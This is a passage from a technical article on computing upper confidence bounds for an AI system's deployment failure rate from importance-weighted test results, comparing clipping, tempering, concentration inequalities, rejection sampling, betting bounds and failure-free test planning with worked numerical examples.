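Exp(D) is only the center of a range, and the range can be wide. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition under which the ratio of the estimate to R approaches one as n grows, even if failures become rarer at the same time. The ratio converges to one if and only if the weight of a failure picked at random from those that would occur in deployment, divided by n · R, shrinks to zero.

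The denominator n · R is the expected total weight of the failures, which is 37 in the example, so the quantity is the share of that total that one failure contributes. An agentic failure contributes 4/37, or 11%, and an everyday failure contributes 1.6%. The theorem describes a limit and doesn't set a threshold for a given test set, but these shares show which kind of failure affects the estimate most.

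When log w varies widely, the condition requires far more than exp(D) tests. With 100 shifted features, log w has a mean of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 5 over deployment inputs. Allowing for inputs two standard deviations above the mean raises the requirement from 270,000 tests to about 6 billion. If every kind of input fails equally often, the requirement grows by another factor of 1/R because failures are rare.

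Beh and colleagues also prove that the expected number of failures in the test set can grow without limit while the estimate doesn't approach the true rate. Suppose long documents make up 1% of deployment prompts but only 1 in 100,000 prompts from the test source, so their weight is 1,000. The model fails on half of them, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the 0.366% from the other four categories, so R is about 0.87%. A set of 10,000 tests will still contain about 22 failures, but 90% of such sets will contain no long documents, which account for more than half of the failures in deployment.

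### Heavy weights that the sample missed

In those 90% of test sets, the effective sample size is still 6,470. In a test set with one long document, it is about 117. The large-sample formula gives 870, but hardly any test set would yield a value near that. The evaluator computes the effective sample size from the weights in the sample, so it is high when the heavy weights are absent, which is when the estimated failure rate is most likely to be too low.

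The estimates are just as skewed. In about 95% of test sets, no long document fails, and the estimates average about 0.37%. In the remaining 5%, each failure on a long document adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. The average over all test sets is the true rate, 0.87%. Kouw and Loog derive this skew from the estimate's third moment, which depends on the squared weights averaged over deployment, whereas the variance depends on the unsquared weights. A few extreme weights therefore increase the skew even more than the variance. In their one-feature simulation, the skew faded at small sample sizes, but they warn that those samples may not be enough with more features.

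An estimated standard error has the same defect. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below the tolerance, whatever the pair of distributions. But no single sample size is large enough to give an accurate estimate for every pair. The size in their proof is astronomically large, so they add a practical example. The sampled inputs are counts of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the inputs of interest are counts from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity to estimate is 1. With samples of up to a million, the estimated standard deviation remained fairly small throughout and was a misleading measure of the actual error.

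They propose requiring that the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over many simulated samples, be below a threshold such as 1%. In the coin example, this check showed that small samples were inadequate. They also construct a case in which it fails. The test distribution is uniform over N inputs, one of which makes up slightly more than half of deployment. Until a sample of size n contains that input, all the weights equal ½ and the largest share is 1/n. The average weight of ½ would indicate the problem here, but with the long documents the average would be 0.99, too close to one to be conclusive.

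#### Weights in the deployment sample

E_P[w²] equals the average of w over deployment, so an evaluator can also estimate it from deployment prompts, where the heavily weighted kinds are more common. A log of 5,000 requests would contain about 50 long documents, each with a weight of 1,000, and the average weight would be about 11.5, far above the 1.55 from the test set. This requires a method that can give a weight to any prompt, which rules out kernel mean matching, and the weights must be accurate for kinds of prompt that are nearly absent from the tests.

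One could also generate more prompts from the test source and compute their weights, which takes little work because nobody has to grade the responses. A million prompts would include about ten long documents.

#### The Pareto tail diagnostic

A tail diagnostic extrapolates from the largest sampled weights to larger ones. It assumes that, far out in the tail, the probability that a weight exceeds v falls roughly as v^(−1/k). The evaluator takes the largest weights, typically about 3√n of them (300 out of 10,000), and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed the next largest weight. A fitted shape k below ½ indicates that E_P[w²] is finite. A k between ½ and 1 indicates that the average weight is finite but E_P[w²] is not. A common rule of thumb is not to rely on the estimate when k is above 0.7.

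If the test and deployment distributions are normal with the same mean, and the standard deviation of the tests is s times that of deployment, with s below one, then k = 1 − s². The cases in Cortes and colleagues have s equal to 0.75, 0.3 and 0.1, which give k = 0.44, 0.91 and 0.99. The limit of k = ½ corresponds to s = 0.71, which is their threshold for a finite variance.

The fitted k can be large even when all the averages are finite. With 100 shifted features, E_P[w²] is finite and k is zero in theory, but a fit to 10,000 sampled weights would give a value well above one. The fitted value is more useful here than the theoretical one, because 10,000 tests are far too few.

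The diagnostic works for weights that vary smoothly, such as those from a classifier. Category weights have no tail to fit; in the example, the 300 largest are all 4. The fit also cannot reveal a separate group of inputs with a weight of 1,000 when the sample contains none of them. Fitting a tail to the weights of the failures alone would be more relevant to R, but 22 failures are too few.

### Clipping

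Clipping replaces every weight above a cap c by c, so that no single failure can dominate the estimate. The clipped estimate is too low, and the derivation shows by how much at most. Split the probability of each input under deployment into two parts:

Q(x) = min(Q(x), c · P(x)) + [Q(x) − min(Q(x), c · P(x))]

For inputs that the tests can contain, the first part equals P(x) · min(w(x), c). Multiplying it by f(x) and adding up over all inputs gives E_P[min(w, c) · failure], which is what the clipped estimate measures. The second part is never negative and adds up to 1 − E_P[min(w, c)]. Since f(x) is at most 1, the failures in the second part cannot exceed that sum. Hence

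R ≤ E_P[min(w, c) · failure] + 1 − E_P[min(w, c)]

The bound also covers inputs that the test set could not contain. P(x) is zero for these inputs, so the second part already includes their whole deployment probability, and ε does not need to be added separately.

In the four-category example, a cap of 2 halves the weight of the agentic tests. The weighted failures fall from 37 to 27, for an estimate of 0.27%, and the standard deviation of the estimate falls from about 0.10 to 0.06 percentage points. But the clipped weights average only 0.9, because the cap discards half of the agentic traffic. The worst-case calculation assumes that all of the discarded traffic fails, which adds 10 percentage points to the estimate and gives a bound of 10.27%. Dividing by the sum of the clipped weights would give 0.30%, with no allowance for the discarded traffic.

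Clipping works much better for the rare long documents. A cap of 4 cuts the weight of a long document from 1,000 to 4 and leaves the other categories' weights unchanged. The second part of the bound is then just under 1 percentage point, and the bound is about 1.36%, above the true rate of 0.87%. The bound varies little from one test set to the next, whereas the unclipped estimate is usually near 0.37% and occasionally above 10%. Clipping adds little to the bound when the heavily weighted inputs are a small share of deployment.

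Before choosing a cap c, the evaluator can calculate, without any grades, the share of deployment that the capped weights leave out, 1 − E_P[min(w, c)]. This share is an average over deployment inputs, where an input counts as 1 − c/w if its weight w exceeds c, 1 if it is uncovered, and 0 otherwise. In the example, agentic inputs make up 20% of deployment and each counts as 1 − 2/4, which again gives 10 points.

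Cortes and colleagues expect clipping to be less useful when large weights reflect a real difference between the distributions than when they result from errors in estimating the weights. In their experiment, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, when it made the classifier worse. They had more success sorting the tests by weight into groups and giving each test the average weight of its group. In the example, merging health advice with agentic tasks would give each category a weight of 2 and produce an estimate of 0.31%. The weights would still average one, so the check on the average weight would not reveal that agentic tasks have half the weight they should.

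### Tempering

Tempering raises every weight to a power a between 0 and 1. The evaluator ignores the weights when a = 0 and applies them in full when a = 1. Simulation specialists use tempering to bring the sampling distribution and the distribution of interest closer together, which Sanz-Alonso notes can be more convenient than drawing a larger sample.

Tempered, self-normalized weights give an estimate of the failure rate for a distribution between P and Q. In the example with a = ½, the weights become 0.77, 1, 1.15 and 2, and the estimate is 0.28%. Agentic tasks make up 10.4% of the weighted tests, compared with 20% of deployment. An upper limit on R must add the share of deployment that the weighted tests underrepresent, which is 9.6 percentage points for agentic tasks and 2.0 for health advice.

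| Treatment | Effective tests | Effective failures | Estimate | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 6,470 | 14 | 0.37% | 0 points |
| Clipping at 3 | 7,540 | 16 | 0.32% | 5 points |
| Clipping at 2 | 8,560 | 19 | 0.27% | 10 points |
| Tempering with a = ½ | 9,230 | 19 | 0.28% | 11.6 points |

In this table, a larger effective sample size comes with a less accurate estimate. If an evaluator reported only the effective sample size, tempering would look like the best of the four. Tempered estimates are more useful for checking how strongly the result depends on the weights. As *a* rises from 0 to ½ to 1, the estimate rises from 0.22% to 0.28% to 0.37%, so the kinds of prompt that are more common in deployment also fail more often.

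Tempering does not fix the estimate when the distributions are far apart. With 100 shifted features, the means of P and Q are 5 standard deviations apart, and tempering moves the target to a distance of 5a from the mean of P. With a = 0.4, the effective sample size looks usable at about 183 out of 10,000, but the target is still 3 standard deviations from deployment, and the share of deployment that it underrepresents is 87%.

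## Computing an upper bound when the weights are known

Suppose every weight is exactly right, the tests are independent, and they cover all of deployment. The evaluator needs a 95% upper confidence bound on R. Many formulas provide one, but on the four-category example the bounds range from 0.63% to about 25%.

Here R̂ is the plain estimate (0.37% in the example), δ is the allowed error probability (5%), and L is ln(1/δ), about 3.00. Each test has a weighted result wᵢyᵢ, which is 0 for a pass and wᵢ for a failure. Weighted results lie between 0 and the largest weight M, here 4, and their average over the test distribution is R by the reweighting identity. The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply to them directly because it requires every result to be 0 or 1.

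### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the weighted results. The probability that the average of n independent values between 0 and M falls more than t below its true mean is at most exp(−2nt²/M²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

R ≤ R̂ + M · √(L / 2n)

In the example, the margin is 4 × √(3.00/20,000), or 4.9 percentage points, so the bound is 5.3%. To reduce the margin to the size of the estimate, the evaluator would need about 1.75 million tests.

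The margin is so wide because the inequality holds for any variable with values in the range, including one that equals 0 half the time and M the other half. That variable has a variance of M²/4 = 4. The weighted results in the example have a variance of 0.0098, about 400 times smaller.

### Bernstein's inequality and the rarity of failures

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of a single weighted result, σ². The probability that the average falls more than t below its mean is at most

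exp( −(n t² / 2) / (σ² + M t / 3) )

Setting this equal to δ, solving for t and simplifying gives

R ≤ R̂ + 2ML/(3n) + √(2σ²L/n)

The evaluator doesn't know σ² and has to replace it with something at least as large. Since y is 0 or 1, the squared weighted result (wy)² is at most w², so σ² is at most E_P[w²]. Cortes and colleagues state the bound in this form. In the example, E_P[w²] is 1.55, the two added terms are 0.08 and 3.04 percentage points, and the bound is 3.5%.

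A second way to limit σ² uses the fact that w²y is at most M · wy, because no weight exceeds M. The average of wy is R, so σ² is at most M · R. R now appears on both sides of the inequality, which makes it a quadratic in √R with the solution

√R ≤ ½ · [b + √(b² + 4a)], where a = R̂ + 2ML/(3n) and b = √(2ML/n)

In the example a is 0.0045 and b is 0.049, so √R is at most 0.096 and the bound is 0.92%.

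This change matters more than any other in the section. E_P[w²] would be the average squared result if every test failed, so it stays at 1.55 however good the system is. With that limit, the bound on 10,000 tests can never be lower than 3.1%. M · R shrinks with the failure rate, and at the estimated rate it is 0.0148, about 100 times smaller than E_P[w²]. Cortes and colleagues prove a family of limits on the average squared result, with E_P[w²] at one end and M · R at the other.

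The evaluator can also estimate the variance from the sample. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality does this, with V̂ as the sample variance of the weighted results:

R ≤ R̂ + √(2V̂ · ln(2/δ) / n) + 7M · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Both the average and the variance can now come out too low by chance, so we allot half of δ to each, and L becomes ln(2/δ) = 3.69. In the example, the variance term is 0.27 points and the last term is 0.34, which gives a bound of 0.98%. The sample variance is a third lower than M · R, but the last term, which allows for failures with large weights that the sample missed, adds more to the bound than the lower variance removes.

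Hoeffding also proved a sharper inequality, of which the square-root formula is a simplification. If the true rate is R₀, the probability of an estimate as low as R̂ is at most

exp( −n · h(R̂/M, R₀/M) ), where h(a, b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The bound is the R₀ at which this equals 5%, and in the example that R₀ is 0.75%. The formula gives a tighter bound when failures are rare, without a separate limit on the variance, because a variable between 0 and M with a small mean cannot vary much.

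### Rejection sampling

The evaluator can instead turn the test set into a smaller sample from deployment and count failures in the ordinary way. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, use this method to build sets of labels that contain the right answer with a stated probability. For a failure rate, the steps are:

1. For each test, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and keep the test if the number is at most w/M.
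2. Count the surviving tests and the failures among them.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson bound from these two counts.

A test has input x and survives with probability P(x) · w(x)/M = Q(x)/M. Summing this over all inputs gives 1/M, so about n/M tests survive, and each survivor has input x with probability Q(x). The survivors are therefore independent draws from the deployment distribution.

| Category | Chance of survival | Expected survivors | Expected surviving failures |
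|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 15% | 750 | 0.75 |
| Coding | 25% | 750 | 1.5 |
| Health advice | 33% | 500 | 2 |
| Long agentic tasks | 100% | 500 | 5 |
| All | 25% | 2,500 | 9.25 |

With 9 failures among 2,500 survivors, the 95% bound is 0.63%. This is lower than any of the bounds above, although the method discards three-quarters of the tests and more than half of the failures.

This is partly because the discarded tests have small weights. Every agentic task is kept, and agentic failures contribute 80 of the 98.5 total in the sum of squared weights, which determines the precision of the estimate. The 22 failures were equivalent to about 14 equally weighted ones, and about 9 remain.

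In return, the number of failures among the survivors has an exact binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities hold for many distributions at once, which makes them loose even for plain counts. For the same 9 failures in 2,500 tests, Hoeffding's sharper inequality gives an upper bound of 0.74%, and Clopper–Pearson gives 0.63%. With many failures, the exact margin is about 1.64 standard errors, and the margin from the inequalities is about 2.45.

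#### The cost of the random draw

Two evaluators with the same grades can get different bounds. The five agentic failures always survive, but whether each of the other 17 survives depends on the random numbers. In about nine draws out of ten, between 7 and 12 failures survive, and the bound is between 0.53% and 0.78%. The 95% guarantee covers the random numbers as well as the choice of tests. Park and colleagues point out that the draw happens only once and that δ already includes the chance of an unlucky draw.

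An evaluator who repeats the draw and reports the lowest bound loses this guarantee. After 100 draws, there is an even chance that at least one kept only the five agentic failures, which gives a bound of 0.42%. To prevent this, the evaluator can fix the seed of the random number generator before anyone sees the grades, and publish it.

Another solution is to draw many times, compute each bound at 97.5% confidence and report the median. The median is below R only if at least half of the bounds are. Each bound is below R with probability at most 2.5%, so on average at most 2.5% of them are, and the chance that half or more are is at most 5%. In the example the median is about 0.68%. It hardly depends on the seed, but it is 0.05 points looser.

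### A separate bound for each category

When the weights depend only on a category, the evaluator can compute a Clopper–Pearson bound for each category and combine the bounds using the deployment shares. If U_c is the bound for category c with error probability δ_c, and the δ_c add up to δ, then with 95% confidence

R ≤ Σ Q(c) · U_c

Dividing the 5% equally gives each category a bound at 98.75% confidence.

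| Category | Failures / tests | Bound at 98.75% | Share of deployment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 5 / 5,000 | 0.26% | 30% | 0.08 points |
| Coding | 6 / 3,000 | 0.47% | 30% | 0.14 points |
| Health advice | 6 / 1,500 | 0.94% | 20% | 0.19 points |
| Long agentic tasks | 5 / 500 | 2.53% | 20% | 0.51 points |
| All | 22 / 10,000 | | 100% | 0.91 points |

The total of 0.91% is higher than the rejection-sampling bound because it allows for bad luck in all four categories at once, which is much less likely than bad luck in one. Dividing the 5% unequally lowers the bound only slightly, for example to 0.89% if agentic tasks get 3 percentage points, health advice 1, coding 0.6 and everyday questions 0.4. The evaluator has to choose the division before seeing the failures.

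This method also works when the evaluator decided in advance how many tests of each kind to run. In the table, agentic tasks contribute more than half of the bound but make up a twentieth of the tests, so extra tests there would reduce the uncertainty most.

### Bounds from betting

A newer group of methods treats the tests as a series of bets against a candidate failure rate R₀. The evaluator starts with a capital of 1 and, after each test, multiplies it by

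1 + b · (R₀ − wᵢyᵢ)

The stake b is a number between 0 and 1/M. A pass multiplies the capital by slightly more than 1, and a failure with weight w multiplies it by about 1 − bw. If the true rate is R₀ or higher, the factor averages at most 1, so the expected capital never exceeds 1 and the probability that it ends at 20 or more is at most 1/20. If the capital reaches 20, the evaluator can rule out R₀. The upper bound is the lowest rate the evaluator can rule out.

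With a stake of b = 1/8, half of the maximum, and R₀ = 0.70%, the 9,978 passes multiply the capital by about 6,130 and the 22 failures divide it by about 307, which leaves 20. The bound is therefore 0.70%, and computing it discards no tests and uses no random numbers. The evaluator has to set the stake in advance, but a poor guess loosens the bound only a little. Stakes of 1/16 and 3/16 give 0.89% and 0.72%. M only limits the stake, so the bound would still be 0.70% if the largest weight were 8.

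Waudby-Smith and Ramdas proposed a rule that adapts the stake to the variance of the results so far. In *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025) apply it to weighted results and find it less conservative than empirical Bernstein or a combination of Hoeffding's sharper inequality with one by Bentkus. They tested it on error rates of 5% and 10%, but it works poorly when failures are rare. With 10,000 tests, the rule raises the stake to the maximum of 1/M after about 700 tests without a failure. A single agentic failure then divides the capital by M/R₀, which is about 570 at R₀ = 0.70%. Limiting the stake to half the maximum avoids this and preserves the guarantee.

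#### Choosing among several settings

Almeida and colleagues developed their method for learn-then-test, a procedure for choosing a setting such as the threshold of a safety filter. The evaluator lists the settings in advance, starting with the one expected to be safest, then checks for each in turn whether the data rule out a failure rate above a chosen limit, stopping at the first setting that fails this check. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that all the earlier settings are within the limit, without having to divide the 5% chance of error among them. Almeida and colleagues prove that, under covariate shift, any valid test of the average weighted result can serve as the check.

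They tried this on bank-account fraud data, aiming to keep false alarms below 5%. Without weights, the false-alarm rate for one group of customers reached twice that level. With weights, both betting and rejection sampling kept it below 5% in all but one case, where it was about 0.25 percentage points too high. Betting missed fewer frauds than rejection sampling, but they note that the opposite can happen in individual cases.

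#### Stopping at any time

With a betting bound, the evaluator may check the bound after every test and stop whenever it is low enough. This is valid by Ville's inequality. If the expected capital never rises, the probability that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Bounds with this property are called anytime-valid. If failures occurred at the same rate as in the example, an evaluator who wanted to show that R is below 1% could stop after about 4,400 tests.

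If a bound for a fixed number of tests is recomputed after each batch, it is above R with 95% probability at any one time, but the probability that it is above R every time is lower. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that, in the unweighted case, any safety margin set in advance that shrinks faster than √(ln ln n / n) is certain to be too small at some point if testing continues forever. The usual margins shrink like 1/√n, which is slightly faster.

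Anytime-valid bounds need the tests in random order. If the evaluator ran all 5,000 everyday questions first, those tests alone would give a bound of 0.54% with b = 1/8, and an evaluator who stopped there would have run no agentic tasks. When a test set is sorted by source, Almeida and colleagues shuffle it several times and average the capital over the shuffles.

### Bounds without a largest weight

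Weights from a classifier may have no known upper limit, and nearly all of the bounds above then fail. A test set can always have missed a failure with an enormous weight. Hultberg and colleagues solve this by working with the passes. The weighted passes, w(1 − y), average 1 − R, and an upper bound on R follows if they are unlikely to be far *above* their average. The proof uses the inequality exp(x − x²/2) ≤ 1 + x, which holds for every x ≥ 0, so the weights can be as large as they like. The result is

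R ≤ R̂ + (1 − w̄) + u/n, where u = √( 2(W + ρ) · ln( 1 + √((W + ρ)/ρ) / (2δ) ) )

Here w̄ is the average weight in the test set, W is the sum of the squared weights, and ρ is a constant that the evaluator chooses beforehand. In the example, w̄ is 1 and W is 15,467. With ρ = 1,500, the last term is 3.5 percentage points, so the bound is 3.8%. The bound is anytime-valid as long as ρ does not depend on n.

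The term 1 − w̄ accounts for high-weight inputs missing from the sample. If the test set contains none of the rare long documents from the earlier example, its average weight is about 0.99 and the formula adds about one percentage point for them. But W includes the weights of the passes, so the margin stays at about 3.5 points however rare failures are. Cortes and colleagues give another bound that allows unlimited weights and requires only that E_P[w²] is finite. Its margin shrinks more slowly than usual, in proportion to n^(−3/8).

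#### The self-normalized estimate

Guarantees for the self-normalized estimate are weaker. Almeida and colleagues quote a bound by Kuzborskij and Szepesvári that requires the exact value of E_P[w²]. Applied to passes, it gives about 25% in the example, even with the best choice of its free constant. This is partly because its error probability includes a factor of n + 1, which raises L from 3.0 to 12.2.

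In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) study systems that change as they collect data. Their estimator reduces to the self-normalized one when the data come from a single fixed distribution. They also add an imaginary next test and assume it has the worst possible outcome. Their high-probability guarantee holds only in the limit of many observations.

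When failures are rare, the plain estimate is almost as precise as the self-normalized one. Self-normalization mainly removes the effect of chance variation in the total weight, and this effect is small when most weighted results are zero. In the example, the standard error is 0.0990 points with self-normalization and 0.0992 without it.

#### Guarantees that hold only on average

Some methods guarantee that the failure rate, averaged over test sets, is below a limit. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) extends one of these methods to weighted data. A guarantee on the average is much weaker than a confidence bound. For the standard unweighted version with 500 data points and a limit of 10%, Hultberg and colleagues calculate a 48% chance of drawing data for which the true rate is above the limit.

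#### The normal approximation

The normal approximation is the simplest formula and does not need M:

R ≲ R̂ + 1.645 · √(V̂/n)

The formula gives an upper bound of 0.53%, lower than every bound with a guarantee. It is accurate for large samples but too optimistic with 22 unequally weighted failures. If the measured failure rates were the true ones, the bound would fall below R in about 10% of test sets, twice the intended share. Most of those test sets would contain two or fewer agentic failures.

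### The limit set by E[w²]

Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that the dependence on E_P[w²] is unavoidable in general. Consider a system that fails on every input. Its plain estimate is simply the average weight in the test set, which has a variance of (E_P[w²] − 1)/n. They show that, if the variance of the weights is at least M²/n, the estimate misses R by at least

√( (E_P[w²] − 1) / 4n )

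with at least a small fixed probability, about 0.1%. This distance is half a standard error, and the normal approximation suggests that misses of this size actually happen about 60% of the time. In the example the distance is 0.37 points, the same size as the failure rate that the evaluator is trying to measure. No margin for the plain estimate that is valid for every system can ignore E_P[w²].

The result is consistent with a bound of 0.63%, because it concerns a system that always fails, whereas failures are rare in the example. When failures are rare, the relevant quantity is the average of w²y, which reaches M · R if every failure falls on an input with the largest weight. An evaluator who knows only R and M cannot assume a lower value.

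### Choosing a bound

The table compares the results on the example. In the last column, the evaluator has the same 10,000 weighted results but can say only that no weight exceeds 40, as might happen with weights from a classifier.

| Bound | M = 4 | M = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized, with E_P[w²] known | 25% | 25% |
| Hoeffding, square-root form | 5.3% | 49% |
| Weighted passes (Hultberg and colleagues) | 3.8% | 3.8% |
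| Bernstein, variance at most E_P[w²] | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.98% | 4.1% |
| Bernstein, variance at most M · R | 0.92% | 4.4% |
| Separate categories | 0.91% | needs categories |
| Hoeffding, sharper form | 0.75% | 2.2% |
| Betting with a fixed stake | 0.70% (b = 1/8) | 1.6% (b = 1/40) |
| Rejection sampling | 0.63% | usually 1.2% or 1.9% |
| Normal approximation (no guarantee) | 0.53% | 0.53% |

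It helps to calculate n · R̂/M first, which is the number of failures expected to survive rejection sampling. It is 9.25 in the example and 0.9 when M is 40. If it is below about five, every guaranteed bound will be well above the estimate, and the best remedy is to run more tests of the heavily weighted kinds. When it reaches the hundreds, the choice of formula hardly matters. For example, with a million tests at the same failure rates and M = 4, the rejection-sampling, empirical Bernstein and M · R bounds are all between 0.39% and 0.40%.

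Between those extremes, rejection sampling is usually best if the failures have weights close to M, and betting is better if M is much larger than those weights. To compare the two, the evaluator can compute a typical failure weight by dividing the sum of the failures' squared weights by the sum of their weights, which gives 98.5/37 = 2.7 in the example. In large test sets, betting gives the smaller upper bound when this typical weight is less than about 45% of M. In the example it is 67% of M, so rejection sampling gives the smaller bound. With M = 40 and a million tests, rejection sampling would give a bound of about 0.44% and betting about 0.40%.

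Practical needs can matter more than a difference of a few hundredths of a point. Betting suits an evaluator who wants to stop early or needs others to be able to reproduce the result exactly. Separate categories suit a test set with a planned number of tests of each kind. If one rare kind of input makes M huge, such as the long documents with a weight of 1,000, rejection sampling would keep only about 10 of the 10,000 tests, and clipping the weights first is much better.

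The evaluator has to choose a method before seeing the grades, because the lowest of several 95% bounds is not a 95% bound. To use two methods, the evaluator can compute each bound at 97.5% confidence and report the lower one. In the example, rejection sampling then gives 0.68% and betting gives 0.75%, so the evaluator would report 0.68%.

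## Failure-free test sets and planning the tests in advance

If all 10,000 tests in the four-category example had passed, every weighted result would be zero, as would the plain estimate and the sample variance, so the normal approximation would give an upper bound of 0%. The test results wouldn't justify that bound, because a system that fails on one in 10,000 inputs in every category would still pass all 10,000 tests about 37% of the time.

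### The bound after a clean test set

No weight exceeds M, so the failure rate in deployment is at most M times the failure rate under the test distribution:

R = Σ P(x) · w(x) · f(x) ≤ M · Σ P(x) · f(x)

Call the last sum r. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−n · r). If r were larger than ln(1/δ)/n, that chance would be below δ. With confidence 1 − δ, therefore,

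R ≤ M · ln(1/δ) / n

In the example, the bound is 4 × 3.00/10,000, or 0.12%. Without any shift, M would be 1 and the bound would be 0.03%. The 10,000 failure-free tests give the same bound as 2,500 failure-free tests sampled from deployment.

No valid method can give a tighter bound after a clean test set without further assumptions. A system that fails on 0.6% of agentic tasks and on nothing else has a failure rate of 0.12% in deployment, and it passes all 500 agentic tests 5% of the time. If a method reported a bound of 0.10% after every clean test set, a system with a failure rate of 0.11%, all of it on agentic tasks, would pass every test more than 5% of the time, and its failure rate would exceed the reported bound each time.

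The effective sample size is misleading here. Dividing 3.00 by 6,470 gives a bound of 0.046%, but a system with that failure rate would pass every test 31% of the time if all its failures were on agentic tasks.

When there are no failures, Hoeffding's sharper inequality automatically gives a bound of 0.12%, and rejection sampling gives the same bound apart from chance variation in the number of survivors. The other guaranteed bounds are looser, at 0.24% for betting with a stake of 1/8, 0.30% for separate categories, and 0.34% for empirical Bernstein. Using the zero-failure formula after a clean result and a betting bound otherwise would raise the guaranteed limit on the error probability from 5% to 10%, because each of the two bounds can be wrong with probability up to 5%.

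If the 500 agentic tasks come from 20 templates, and the system always passes or always fails on a given template, they count as only 20 independent tests and the bound rises from 0.12% to 2.8%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the independence assumption and finds that further failure-free testing can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in a bound.

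### The derivation from nuclear protection systems

Failure-free test sets are normal in the nuclear industry. A protection system shuts a reactor down when a measurement such as temperature or pressure leaves its safe range, and each event that requires it to act is called a demand. If the software fails on a simulated demand, engineers correct it and restart the tests. The protection system of the British power station Sizewell B went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands.

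The generally recommended methods treat any change in use as invalidating earlier evidence, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) point out in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) showed how to keep the evidence when only the mix of demands changes, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*.

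They start from the failure rates that a clean test set leaves possible. Let category c have n_c tests and an unknown failure rate f_c. A set of failure rates is compatible with the clean result if it would produce one with probability at least δ:

(1 − f₁)^n₁ · (1 − f₂)^n₂ · … ≥ δ

The upper bound is the largest value of Σ Q(c) · f_c among all compatible sets. Finding it exactly is awkward, because the solution can lie in many different places. Since (1 − f)ⁿ is at most exp(−n · f), every compatible set also satisfies a simpler condition:

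n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + … ≤ ln(1/δ)

Replacing the exact condition with this one can only raise the bound. The expected number of failures in category c is n_c · f_c, so a test set with no failures is compatible with at most 3.00 expected failures in total. Each expected failure in category c adds 1/n_c to f_c and Q(c)/n_c to R. R is therefore largest when all three expected failures are in the category with the largest Q(c)/n_c.

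| Category | Tests | Share of deployment | Failure rate with all 3 expected failures | Resulting R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 5,000 | 30% | 0.06% | 0.018% |
| Coding | 3,000 | 30% | 0.10% | 0.030% |
| Health advice | 1,500 | 20% | 0.20% | 0.040% |
| Long agentic tasks | 500 | 20% | 0.60% | 0.120% |

Since the test share P(c) is n_c/n, the largest Q(c)/n_c is M/n, which gives the bound derived above. The argument holds whether the number of tests per category is fixed or the tests are drawn at random.

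No failure rate can exceed 100%, so if the worst category has only two tests, two expected failures bring its rate to 100% and the third goes to the next worst category. The formula needs no such adjustment when the worst category has at least three tests (five for 99% confidence). A category with no tests can have a 100% failure rate without using any of the expected failures, so its whole share of deployment goes into the bound, as for any uncovered input.

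Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the effect with 3,000 failure-free tests, split into five classes of 234, 540, 6, 720 and 1,500. At first the classes have the same shares in operation as in testing, so the third makes up 0.2% of operational demands.

| Tests | Mix of demands in operation | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Same as in testing | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | Third class rises from 0.2% to 10.2% | 4.0% |
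| 3,300, with 300 more in the third class | Worst rise of 10 points in any one class | 0.23% |
| 4,500, with 300 more in every class | Worst rise of 10 points in any one class | 0.10% |

In the second row, a system could fail on 39% of demands in the third class and still have a 5% chance of passing all six tests. Multiplying 39% by 10.2% gives the 4.0%. The simple formula gives 5.1%, because the exponential approximation is inaccurate for only six tests.

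The 300 extra tests in the third class fully restore the 0.10% bound for a rise in that class. The remaining 0.23% comes from the first class, whose share could rise from 7.8% to 17.8% with only 234 tests. (The paper's table prints 0.223%, but its formula and its text agree on an increase by a factor of 2.3.)

They also reject an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, which amounts to dividing ln(1/δ) by the effective sample size. For the second row, this formula gives about 0.60%, though the paper reports 0.207%. Both figures are far below the correct 4.0%.

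The same argument works for parts of a program. If a run executes part i on average xᵢ times, and the tests executed it nᵢ times without failure, the failure rate per run is at most ln(1/δ) times the largest xᵢ/nᵢ. An evaluator could apply this to the steps of an agentic task. Suppose a task in deployment involves on average 12 shell commands and 0.5 database writes, and the tests included 6,000 commands and 100 writes, all correct. The database writes have the larger ratio, so the bound is 3.00 × 0.5/100, or 1.5% of tasks. This assumes that steps fail independently and that the chance of failure depends only on the type of step.

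### Allocating tests when the deployment mix is uncertain

Before release, an evaluator may know only that agentic tasks will make up somewhere between 10% and 35% of use. The filling argument gives a plan for this situation:

1. Choose the error probability δ and a target T for the upper bound.
2. For each category, write down the largest share of deployment it could plausibly reach, u_c.
3. Run n_c = u_c · ln(1/δ)/T tests in each category, rounded up.

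If all the tests pass, the bound is at most T for every mix within the limits, because Q(c)/n_c is at most T/ln(1/δ) in every category. The table applies this to the example with a target of 0.1%.

| Category | Largest share | Tests needed | Tests already run | Extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 40% | 1,200 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Coding | 40% | 1,200 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Health advice | 25% | 750 | 1,500 | 0 |
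| Long agentic tasks | 35% | 1,050 | 500 | 550 |
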